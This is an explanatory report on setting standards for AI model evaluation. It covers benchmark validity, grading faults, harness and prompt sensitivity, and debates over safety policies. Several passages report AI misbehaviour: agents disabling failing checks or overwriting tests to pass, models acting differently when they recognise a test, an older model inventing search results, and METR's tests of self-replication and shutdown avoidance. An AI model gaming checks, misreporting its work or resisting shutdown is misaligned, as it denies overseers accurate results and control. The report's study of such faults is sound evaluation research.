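# Setting general standards for AI model evaluation while the science is immature

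## What is an evaluation standard, and what makes an evaluation science mature?

AI evaluation is the planned testing of AI models and systems. An evaluator gives a model tasks, records what it does and scores the result to support a stated claim about what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its developer's safeguards prevent misuse. Much of the work concerns large language models, which produce text, computer code or commands for other software and so can attempt almost any task a person can write down.

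*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice of comparing AI systems on common tests back to the 1980s. Much more now depends on the results. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each written safety policies that tie safeguards or release decisions to evaluation results. It also describes how the European Union's AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that present "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk to public health, safety or society.

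An evaluation standard is a shared, written and versioned specification of how to design, run, analyse or report AI model evaluations. It may be voluntary or binding. Paskov and colleagues found no standards for the quality of general-purpose AI evaluations in 2024. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

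### The parts and kinds of evaluation

Most evaluations have the same few parts. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), these include the task, the subject (an exact version of a model, with its settings and tools), the criteria for a good answer, the metric that turns answers into a number, and often a baseline for comparison. In a biology quiz, the criterion might be correctness, the metric the share of questions the model gets right, and the baseline graduate students' score. Carro and colleagues warn against confusing the criterion with the metric, because an evaluator who does so can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice.

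A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. A recent example is DualChem, which Scale AI built with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it consists of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which answered about half of the questions correctly; the best reached about 67%.

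In an agent task the model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and the evaluator usually scores where it ends up. An evaluator might hand the model a program that fails one of its automatic checks and let it search, edit and run the code until the check passes. Such tasks invite shortcuts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), includes among its examples of cheating a model that disables the failing check and leaves the program broken. (The Network is a group of nine countries and the European Union that works on common approaches to testing.)

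Benchmarks and agent tasks are mostly used for capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when it is helped to perform as well as it can. In a safeguard evaluation, the tester acts as an attacker. Meta, for instance, tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with requests for harmful content. A thorough tester would also rephrase the requests, disguise them, or retrain the model to stop it refusing.

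A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) gives the simple example of measuring whether a model uses violent language. An evaluator could count how often it does so over several thousand ordinary conversations. A model may be able to write violent prose but almost never do it, so a capability score is a poor guide to propensity.

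An uplift study is an experiment on people. An evaluator might ask two groups of students to plan the same laboratory procedure, one with access to the model and the other with only an internet search. The difference between the two groups' plans is the model's uplift.

These kinds overlap in practice. The DualChem results include an accuracy score, which measures capability, but Scale also found that models usually answered questions they had themselves flagged as potentially dangerous, which concerns behaviour and safeguards.

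### Five things that people call a standard

A company, a regulator and a research group that all call for "evaluation standards" may want quite different documents. For example, five kinds of standard could apply to a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge, with 500 questions written by professional biologists, that a developer gives to a new model before release.

| Sort of standard | What it would fix for the biology test |
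|---|---|
| Shared terms | Whether "biological knowledge" means recall of facts only, or also the ability to work out why an experiment failed |
| Test method | The wording and order of the questions, the number of attempts, whether the model may search the internet, how the evaluator grades answers |
| Reporting rule | What the evaluator must publish beside the score: model version, settings, number of attempts, margin of error |
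| Pass or fail threshold | The score, say 80%, above which the developer must add safeguards before release |
| Requirement on the evaluator | The training, independence and data security of the people who run the test, and the time they get with the model |

Evaluators have not settled on shared terms. Burden and colleagues point out that regulators and developers use "capability evaluation" for a test of whether a system is safe to deploy, while companies that buy AI use it for a test of whether the system can take over a task. FedScoop explains uplift as help beyond what the user already knows. The Network instead compares the model's help with a status quo such as an internet search, and the same model will usually show less uplift by that measure because a search engine helps too. The Network also uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes that others call that a benchmark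 and keep "evaluation" for the whole exercise. In August 2026 NIST was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, in its request for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

Guidance on test methods is more developed, at least for benchmarks. NIST's voluntary draft guidance from January 2026 covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and analyse the results. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) adds suggestions for uplift studies.

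OpenAI argues that an evaluation report should state the claim the test was meant to support and give evidence that the result is valid. It sorts most claims into three groups: that a model can plausibly produce some capability, that safeguards withstand some attack, or that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. A reader of the biology score needs to know which kind of claim the evaluator meant. Giving every model the same plain prompt is fair for a comparison, but it may badly understate what one of the models could do with better prompting.

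A threshold differs from the rest because it fixes what happens after the test. It also depends on the test method. Apollo Research cites a finding by Anthropic that small changes of format, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), can shift a model's accuracy by about five percentage points. A model that scores 78% with one format might therefore exceed an 80% threshold with another. Companies that sign the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a set of detailed commitments under the AI Act, define "systemic risk tiers" in their own frameworks, so two signatories can both comply while using different thresholds.

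The same Code is the clearest example of requirements on the evaluator. Its indicative qualifications are a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a published and well-regarded evaluation method; or three years of work in a directly relevant field. Evaluation teams must also have enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks and methods. These requirements don't specify which biology questions the team should ask.

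### Validity, reproducibility and portability

A standard of any kind is useful only if it helps people trust the right conclusions from a test. Evaluators borrow most of their vocabulary for discussing whether a conclusion can be trusted from psychology, statistics and the experimental sciences.

The construct is the capability or tendency that a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it and not something else. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a mathematics benchmark. A high score may show that a model can solve the problems found in mathematics tests, or that it has a broader ability to reason, and the second claim needs more evidence. The biology test has the same difficulty, because a model that has absorbed every textbook could score 90% and be of little use to someone whose experiment has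 just failed. DualChem has it too. A research lead at Scale said one of the benchmark's aims was to find out how much uplift a novice gets from a model, but it tests models without novices, so any conclusion about novices needs further evidence.

The Network advises evaluators to define the construct precisely and in advance, state what they leave out, and measure its components separately. It also warns that evaluators who want automatic grading may drift towards measuring what a machine can score instead of what they wanted to know.

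Internal validity is the degree to which a result is true within the test setting and does not come from faults in the procedure. Suppose the correct option in the biology test is (A) far too often, and the model favours (A). The score will then overstate the model's knowledge even of those 500 questions. Contamination also weakens internal validity. If test questions have leaked into the model's training data, the evaluator ends up measuring memory. Paskov and colleagues suggest random question order, adequate sample sizes, and evidence that the developer has not trained the model on the test.

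External validity is the extent to which a test's results hold outside the test. Paskov and colleagues' main example is Meta's test of Llama 3. The test did not account for users removing the safeguards, which they can do cheaply by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), so Paskov and colleagues reject the result as a strong proxy for real-world risk. The Network raises the newer problem that a model may pick up cues that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

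Experts do not quite agree on how these concepts fit together. Paskov and colleagues place construct validity inside external validity, while the Network treats the two as related but separate. The Code of Practice calls for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, with no separate entry for construct validity. Keeping the concepts apart is useful in practice because a test can track real-world outcomes quite well for reasons its designers misunderstand, or can measure the right capability but fail to predict anything because the test conditions are artificial.

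Reproducibility is the degree to which others get the same result from the same described procedure. They need the questions, code, settings and, for steps that involve chance, the random seed or recorded outputs. A reproducible result can still be invalid. For example, if the biology answer key has 20 mistakes, every team that repeats the test will reproduce them. Scale keeps the DualChem data private so that developers cannot train models on it, but this also makes the score harder for outsiders to check.

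Portability is how easily another institution can run a test on its own machines. Paskov and colleagues mention Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and the Task Standard, a common format for tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. Without such tools, an evaluator may have a full description of a test and still need weeks of engineering to repeat it.

### Two accounts of a mature science

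In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, proposed that evaluation would have to mature as engineering fields usually do, and described three stages, using aviation as a comparison. In a nascent field, there are few or no agreed practices, and people are still defining basic terms and trying out procedures. Apollo Research likens this to aviation at the start of the twentieth century, when pioneers mainly wanted aircraft to fly reliably at all. In a maturing field, companies, researchers, auditors and policymakers agree informally on norms, but these cannot yet support comprehensive laws. Apollo Research places aviation in this stage from about 1920 to 1950, citing the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which it dates to 1944. A mature field has formal standards and statistical confidence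 estimates, and the consequences of any given result are clear in advance. According to Apollo Research, aviation reached this stage after about 1960, once regulators enforced detailed rules and statistical analysis began to support safety standards.

A mature field, according to Apollo Research, should be able to answer six questions about its tests:

1. What exactly does the evaluation measure, and do experts agree that this is a good way to measure it?
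2. How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover?
3. How well do the results hold up under other conditions?
4. Do repeated runs give the same result, and how could evaluators make them more consistent?
5. Does the evaluation come with a statistical guarantee?
6. How accurately do results on today's systems predict the behaviour of future ones?

Some of these restate construct validity, external validity and reproducibility. The demand for a guarantee goes further. Apollo Research's example of a guarantee is that a bad outcome occurs less than once in 10,000 uses under normal conditions. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. So 600 trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 200. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 trials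 without a failure, all representative of normal use.

The three stages are a proposal from one organisation, Apollo Research, whose post was a call for collaboration rather than a worked-out theory. Apollo Research noted that parts of the field were at different stages in 2024, when researchers on fairness and bias already had voluntary standards but tests for dangerous capabilities were very new. The stages need not come in order. The AI Act required companies to evaluate their models before evaluators had agreed on basic terms. The Air Commerce Act falls within Apollo Research's middle stage, which complicates using aviation as a timetable for AI.

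Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, start from what any science requires. Researchers need theories they can express as testable hypotheses, and instruments that give consistent results that also hold more generally. Over time, they refine both the instruments and their idea of what they are measuring. One of the paper's examples is the thermometer. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, which led their makers to look for a more reliable liquid, and calibrating them taught scientists more about what temperature is.

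Agreement matters much less in Weidinger and colleagues' account than in Apollo Research's. Every developer could adopt the same 500 biology questions and 80% threshold, and regulators could write both into law, without anyone having a theory of how quiz scores relate to the ability to help with laboratory work. Weidinger and colleagues would also expect the questions to change as evidence emerged from actual use. The two accounts are most alike on Apollo Research's last question, about future systems, because past scores are a weak basis for predicting an untested model unless someone can explain what produced them.

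## How large are the errors in today's evaluations?

Apollo Research and Weidinger et al. both expect a mature science of evaluation to have tests with consistent results. Several teams have measured how far current tests fall short, and found errors ranging from about two percentage points to the entire scale. These errors come from different benchmarks and models, so no one can combine them into a single margin of error for AI evaluation.

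### Faulty tasks and faulty graders

A computer can grade a multiple-choice question by comparing two letters. An agent task is harder to grade because the model may leave behind a changed database, edited files or a paragraph of text, and the evaluator has to write a program that decides whether this counts as success. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked how well such programs work. They collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that won academic awards, and assessed ten of them, including the programming benchmark SWE-bench, against a checklist. Where they found a fault, they ran experiments to measure its effect on scores.

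The checklist covers task validity (an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability in question), outcome validity (the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task) and the quality of reporting. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. All ten had gaps in reporting, and eight were published with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design.

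One of the ten, τ-bench, shows how such a fault arises. The agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow the company's rules. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable, and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the airline's database unchanged, so for this task the grading program checks the database but not what the agent told the customer. An agent that quits immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

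Tasks like this make up 38% of the airline set, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 35%. Some of its passes may have come from failing to act, so the 35% is poor evidence of how well it understood the airline's rules. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that replies with the entire database, so that its answer always includes the text the grader checks for, and it scored 40%.

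Other benchmarks had larger faults. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, kept its test files in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password. An agent that replaced the tests with ones that always pass could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. KernelBench asks for programs that run on graphics processors. Its grader varied the numbers in the inputs but not their shapes or memory layouts, which overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. OSWorld, which tests computer use, understated one leading agent's score on its 46 web-browser tasks by 28 points because 13 of them had stopped working when the websites changed.

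The 38% and 100% figures are scores that a deliberately useless agent can obtain, so they set a limit on how wrong a score could be. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from the work of real AI systems and are better estimates of the error in reported scores.

Benchmarks with a single correct answer per question can be just as faulty. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains original problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, most of which would take a specialist hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected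 or removed 19 of 50.

The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to posts by Epoch AI collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This is plausible, since every model that solves a problem loses the same point if the reference answer is wrong. The errors would have mattered little to someone who only wanted to know which model was best at mathematics, but they could have badly misled someone who wanted to know whether models had reached a certain level, and more so as models improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for the company's flagship model, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. If a third of the reference answers had been wrong, no model could have reached that score by doing the mathematics correctly.

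Few outside mathematicians could have noticed the mistakes, because Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of the 338 remaining problems private. Scale likewise keeps DualChem private.

### The same model with two harnesses

The harness is the software around a model during a test. It gives the model its tasks, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model can still see. One measurement of the harness's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions. The model has to work out the goal and rules by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

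In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best results of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ in how much they keep from earlier moves. A game takes many moves, and models such as Astra produce long private reasoning before each one. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning between moves and, when the conversation gets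 too long, replaces the older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
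| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The gap is 45 points when both runs use "high" effort and about 80 points when both use "low". Effort changes the score a great deal under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

Both scores are correct, but they suit different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built. An evaluator who wanted to rule out a dangerous capability would need something like the Provider Adapter score, because a capable attacker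 would not choose the weaker harness.

The error comes from comparing scores obtained with different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a large gain, but it is only about 55 of the 92 points in the popular comparison.

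OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and it recommends that evaluators use its own products' settings, but ARC Prize's results with Astra are consistent with its finding.

### The wording and layout of the prompt

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) reports the best-known figure on prompts. The researchers tested several open models with "few-shot" prompts, which include a few worked examples before the real question, and changed only the layout, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a fairly small model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts. The tasks came from a collection called Super-NaturalInstructions,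 according to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025).

The widest gap between the best and worst prompt layouts was 76 points, but this is a poor guide to the error in a typical score because the gap grows as researchers try more layouts and tasks. Still, larger models, more examples and extra training in following instructions did not remove the sensitivity to layout. The layouts that suited one model were also only weakly related to those that suited another, so an evaluator who gives every model the same prompt may favour one of them by accident.

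Rewording the instructions has similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a study of 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances, in which paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another study it covers, the best prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher than the worst.

All of these models are old by the standards of 2026, but *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that frontier models have a sensitivity qualitatively similar to that of smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, lost roughly 2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, when the researchers added typing errors to the questions. This loss is small, but the leading models score so close together that variation of this size can change their order.

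Restrictions on answer format may matter more. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3% and 88.7% on hard mathematics problems when they could reason freely. Their scores diverged widely when the researchers required a particular output format. A developer who read only the first pair of scores would think the two models were interchangeable.

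*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a much larger figure. Across eight models and three benchmarks, accuracy on the same problems spanned 74.7 points on average under different valid phrasings, and rephrasing made correct answers wrong more often than it made wrong answers correct. However, rephrasing changes a problem more than a typing error does, and may make it harder to follow even when the correct answer stays the same.

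Researchers may also have overstated the problem. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid grading programs, which mark a correct answer wrong if it isn't phrased in the expected form. When the researchers used a language model as the judge instead, the sensitivity shrank, and the judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators. Some of the differences reported in 2023 may therefore have been grading errors. For the strongest models, trivial changes now seem to shift scores by a few points rather than dozens, although the evidence is thin.

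### Weak constructs and missing statistics

A benchmark can have correct answers, a suitable harness and stable prompts and still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on this. It reviews 445 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences from 2018 to 2024, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed language model benchmark. A search of the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles found 2,189 matches. GPT-4o mini screened these and kept 522, which 29 expert reviewers then read to select the final 445.

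About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers usually could not tell whether one model had really beaten another.

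Of the benchmarks, 12.3% also relied entirely on readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The percentages depend on judgement. When two reviewers coded the same sample of 46 articles, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review covers only academic benchmarks, and companies' private tests for dangerous capabilities may be better or worse.

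Zhu and colleagues give an example of what missing statistics can hide. In BIRD, agents turn plain questions into database queries. An outside check had found about 11.65% of the reference answers to be wrong. If a wrong reference answer always reverses the verdict, and *e* is the share of wrong reference answers, then an agent with a measured success rate of *p* has an expected true success rate of

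*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

This correction lowers the leading system's score from 74.9% to about 69%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66.8% to 71.4%. When every system has such an interval, the leader could rank anywhere from first to thirteenth. The correction is rough because a wrong reference answer won't always reverse the verdict, but the original leaderboard didn't show this uncertainty at all.

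Bean and colleagues examined what benchmark designers wrote, while *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines how models score. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in much the same order, and benchmarks that measure different things should agree less. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and set aside eight benchmarks with technical problems, such as scores too close together to separate the models.

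Model rankings from reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings from knowledge benchmarks as with one another, which suggests that the two labels do not refer to separate capabilities. By contrast, pairs of safety benchmarks that both claimed to measure bias, or both claimed to measure refusal of harmful requests, often had correlations close to zero or below it. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, scoring format was about twice as strong a predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models as the concept they were supposed to measure. Benchmarks that used a language model as judge tended to rank models similarly whatever they were supposed to measure. Replacing a rigid grader with a language model, as *Flaw or Artifact?* recommends, may therefore remove one distortion and introduce another.

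BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, is the most worrying case. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

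This method cannot show why a correlation is weak. "Bias" may cover several real but unrelated tendencies, so two good tests of it could disagree. A single general ability may also raise scores on all the capability benchmarks and hide real differences between them.

### Which errors a shared procedure would reduce

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint, sets out what a benchmark score depends on. In slightly simplified form:

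*Y* = *h*(θ; *p*, *r*, *j*) + ε

Here *Y* is the score, θ is the model's underlying capability, which may have several dimensions, and *h* is how a particular version of the benchmark turns capability into a score. The prompting and harness are *p*, the computing budget is *r*, the judge or grading program is *j*, and the noise is ε. A shared procedure can fix or record the benchmark version, *p*, *r* and *j*, and can require an estimate of the noise, but it cannot establish what θ is or whether *h* depends on the capability the evaluator cares about.

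Fairly simple rules would prevent many grading faults. Running an agent that does nothing takes little effort and would have exposed the fault in τ-bench, yet most of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed did not include this check. They also applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications. Its grader had counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command had not run. Fixing the faults removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

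Rules would also help with harnesses and prompts. ARC Prize plans to publish each model's results from both harnesses, clearly labeled, which would make the mistaken comparison with Sol harder to repeat. Evaluators can test a sample of prompt layouts and report the range of scores. The 2023 work on layouts included an algorithm, FormatSpread, that does this quickly.

Procedure helps less with very hard questions. Experts had already vetted FrontierMath and still missed the errors. A second review is a sensible rule, but it depends on people or AI systems that can spot a mistake in research-level mathematics. Documenting harnesses has a similar limit, because an evaluator can describe a harness in full and still not know whether a better one would triple the score.

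Fixing the weak constructs requires new knowledge. If every developer ran BBQ with identical prompts and proper confidence intervals, the results would be easier to reproduce, but accuracy would still be a doubtful measure of bias. Researchers first have to work out which tendencies "bias" covers and how each one appears when people use the model. They also have to learn whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

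Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that tests designed for people lose their meaning when researchers give them to language models without validating them again. Comparing people and models requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Personality questionnaires can fail this requirement. Agreement counts towards a trait on some items and against it on others, so a model that gives the same answer every time can score near the middle of the scale, close to the human average. Sühr and colleagues recommend that researchers compare how individual answers relate to the supposed trait in people and in models before interpreting the total score.

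## Why write standards before the science is settled?

People who favour early standards think that the errors a common procedure could remove are reason enough to begin. Different advocates stress different points, but their case comes down to five premises:

1. Companies and governments already base decisions on evaluations.
2. Without common rules, nobody can compare results or build on them.
3. Developers can choose the method that makes their model look best.
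4. If nobody writes a standard, habits become one anyway.
5. Formal standards take years to write, so anyone who waits for the science to settle will finish too late.

### How well the premises hold

Evaluations can lead a company to make an expensive decision even when they don't settle how large the risk is. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, mainly against people with modest skills who might use its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise the first responsible scaling policies in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, he writes, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

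The premise about comparison is too strong, because an evaluator who runs one test on every model can compare those models well enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gets its baselines by periodically running its own tests on publicly available systems. Comparison becomes difficult when evaluators work differently, as in the press comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol across two harnesses, or when one evaluator spends more effort on the prompts and tools for one model than for another. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) treats how much effort to spend on each model, and how that affects comparisons, as an open question.

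Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in 2023 shows how much choice developers have in testing their models. Google reported a record score on MMLU, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4, using a new prompting technique. When each model instead answered every question 32 times and gave its most common answer, GPT-4 scored higher than Gemini Ultra. Days later, Microsoft published another technique that put GPT-4 narrowly back in front. Looking for better prompts is a normal part of the work, so this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

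On tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer is tempted instead to aim for a low score, which can spare it from having to add new safeguards. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures" as the company prepared for thresholds that would require safeguards it saw no quick way to build. This is one insider's impression, but it is an admission against his employer's interest.

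Practices have become fixed quickly, before anyone had established that they were the best way to organise the work. Anthropic published its voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and the principles behind them later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union.

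There is less evidence on how long drafting takes. In December 2023 NIST asked the public for advice on evaluating AI. Apollo Research replied that there were few authoritative definitions and urged NIST to standardise the meaning of "evaluation", "benchmark" and "red-teaming" (a search for harmful behaviour by testers who act as adversaries). NIST was still asking for definitions in August 2026. Shifting priorities may explain part of the delay, and this is only one agency. Critics of early standards can also point to slow drafting, since correcting a standard may take years too.

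### Barnes's argument about racing

Some advocates have hoped that standards would do more than improve measurement. In 2023 Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, argued that agreed tests could reduce the pressure on developers to race.

She began by asking why anyone would build or release a catastrophically dangerous model. They might wrongly believe it was safe, or they might know it was risky but expect a competitor to do something equally dangerous if they held back. A good test corrects the mistaken belief. If the test is also concrete enough, companies can agree in advance that any model reaching a certain result must have certain safeguards. Each company then has less reason to fear that caution will only let a competitor get ahead.

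Barnes thought such an agreement could include people with very different views of the risk. A developer who doesn't expect dangerous capabilities soon gives up little by promising to act if they appear. She saw poor measurement and distrust of auditors as the main obstacles, so better tests would also make companies more willing to sign. Governments could later make the standard compulsory and would be glad to have one already written.

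Barnes's team tested whether a model could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, even after fine-tuning for the purpose. The researchers gave models parts of this task. In one trial, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had to find where a program used a certain feature. Its search returned nothing, but it then wrote a summary of matches that did not exist. Barnes concluded that fine-tuning alone would not fix the model's confusion.

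Barnes acknowledged that the method was subjective. The team could not let a model really defraud someone, so a person had to invent the victim's replies, and people also had to judge some of the results. Subjectivity is a serious flaw in a standard, because an auditor's opinion of the company could affect the verdict. Barnes proposed to specify the human's part in as much detail as possible and accept that some judgement would remain.

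The same year, METR and Karnofsky developed the idea of responsible scaling policies, which have the same conditional form. Part of the hope came true. Other companies followed Anthropic in adopting such policies, and Karnofsky believes that without something like its policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Anthropic also says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

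The thresholds did much less to create agreement about danger. Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In 2023 it was clear which side of the thresholds text-davinci-003 was on. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to show that it is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

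In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned some requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not weaken any existing safeguard. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Barnes hoped agreed tests would relieve much the same pressure.

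People involved disagree about what failed. Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that METR's original proposal included an escape clause for companies whose rivals did not hold back. He also does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If he is right, agreed tests would have done little to slow it. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic answers that many people understood the conditional commitment to pause as the main safety reason for such policies. Another recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding.

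In May 2026, METR also published an outside review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research (METR, 2026). A reviewer can weigh ambiguous evidence, which isn't possible with a fixed threshold.

Barnes's idea has not had a full trial, because the companies never agreed on a common test and wrote their own thresholds instead. Anthropic's experience is stronger evidence for a narrower point, that a threshold cannot settle a dispute about danger if evaluators cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

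### Wrong methods and false assurance

Critics of early standards worry most that they will lock in the wrong method. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the current standard for risk assessment as a study of a single model when it is publicly released. METR finds periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for risks from misalignment, which arise when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Rules that required only the study at release would direct scarce experts towards less useful work.

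However, companies can fall into this habit without a formal standard, and a written one at least has a version number and someone responsible for revising it. Revision can still be difficult. Karnofsky complains that people treated Anthropic's policy as a "sacred cow", so that any loosening looked dishonourable whatever its merits. People writing early standards would do well to mark the provisional parts as provisional from the start.

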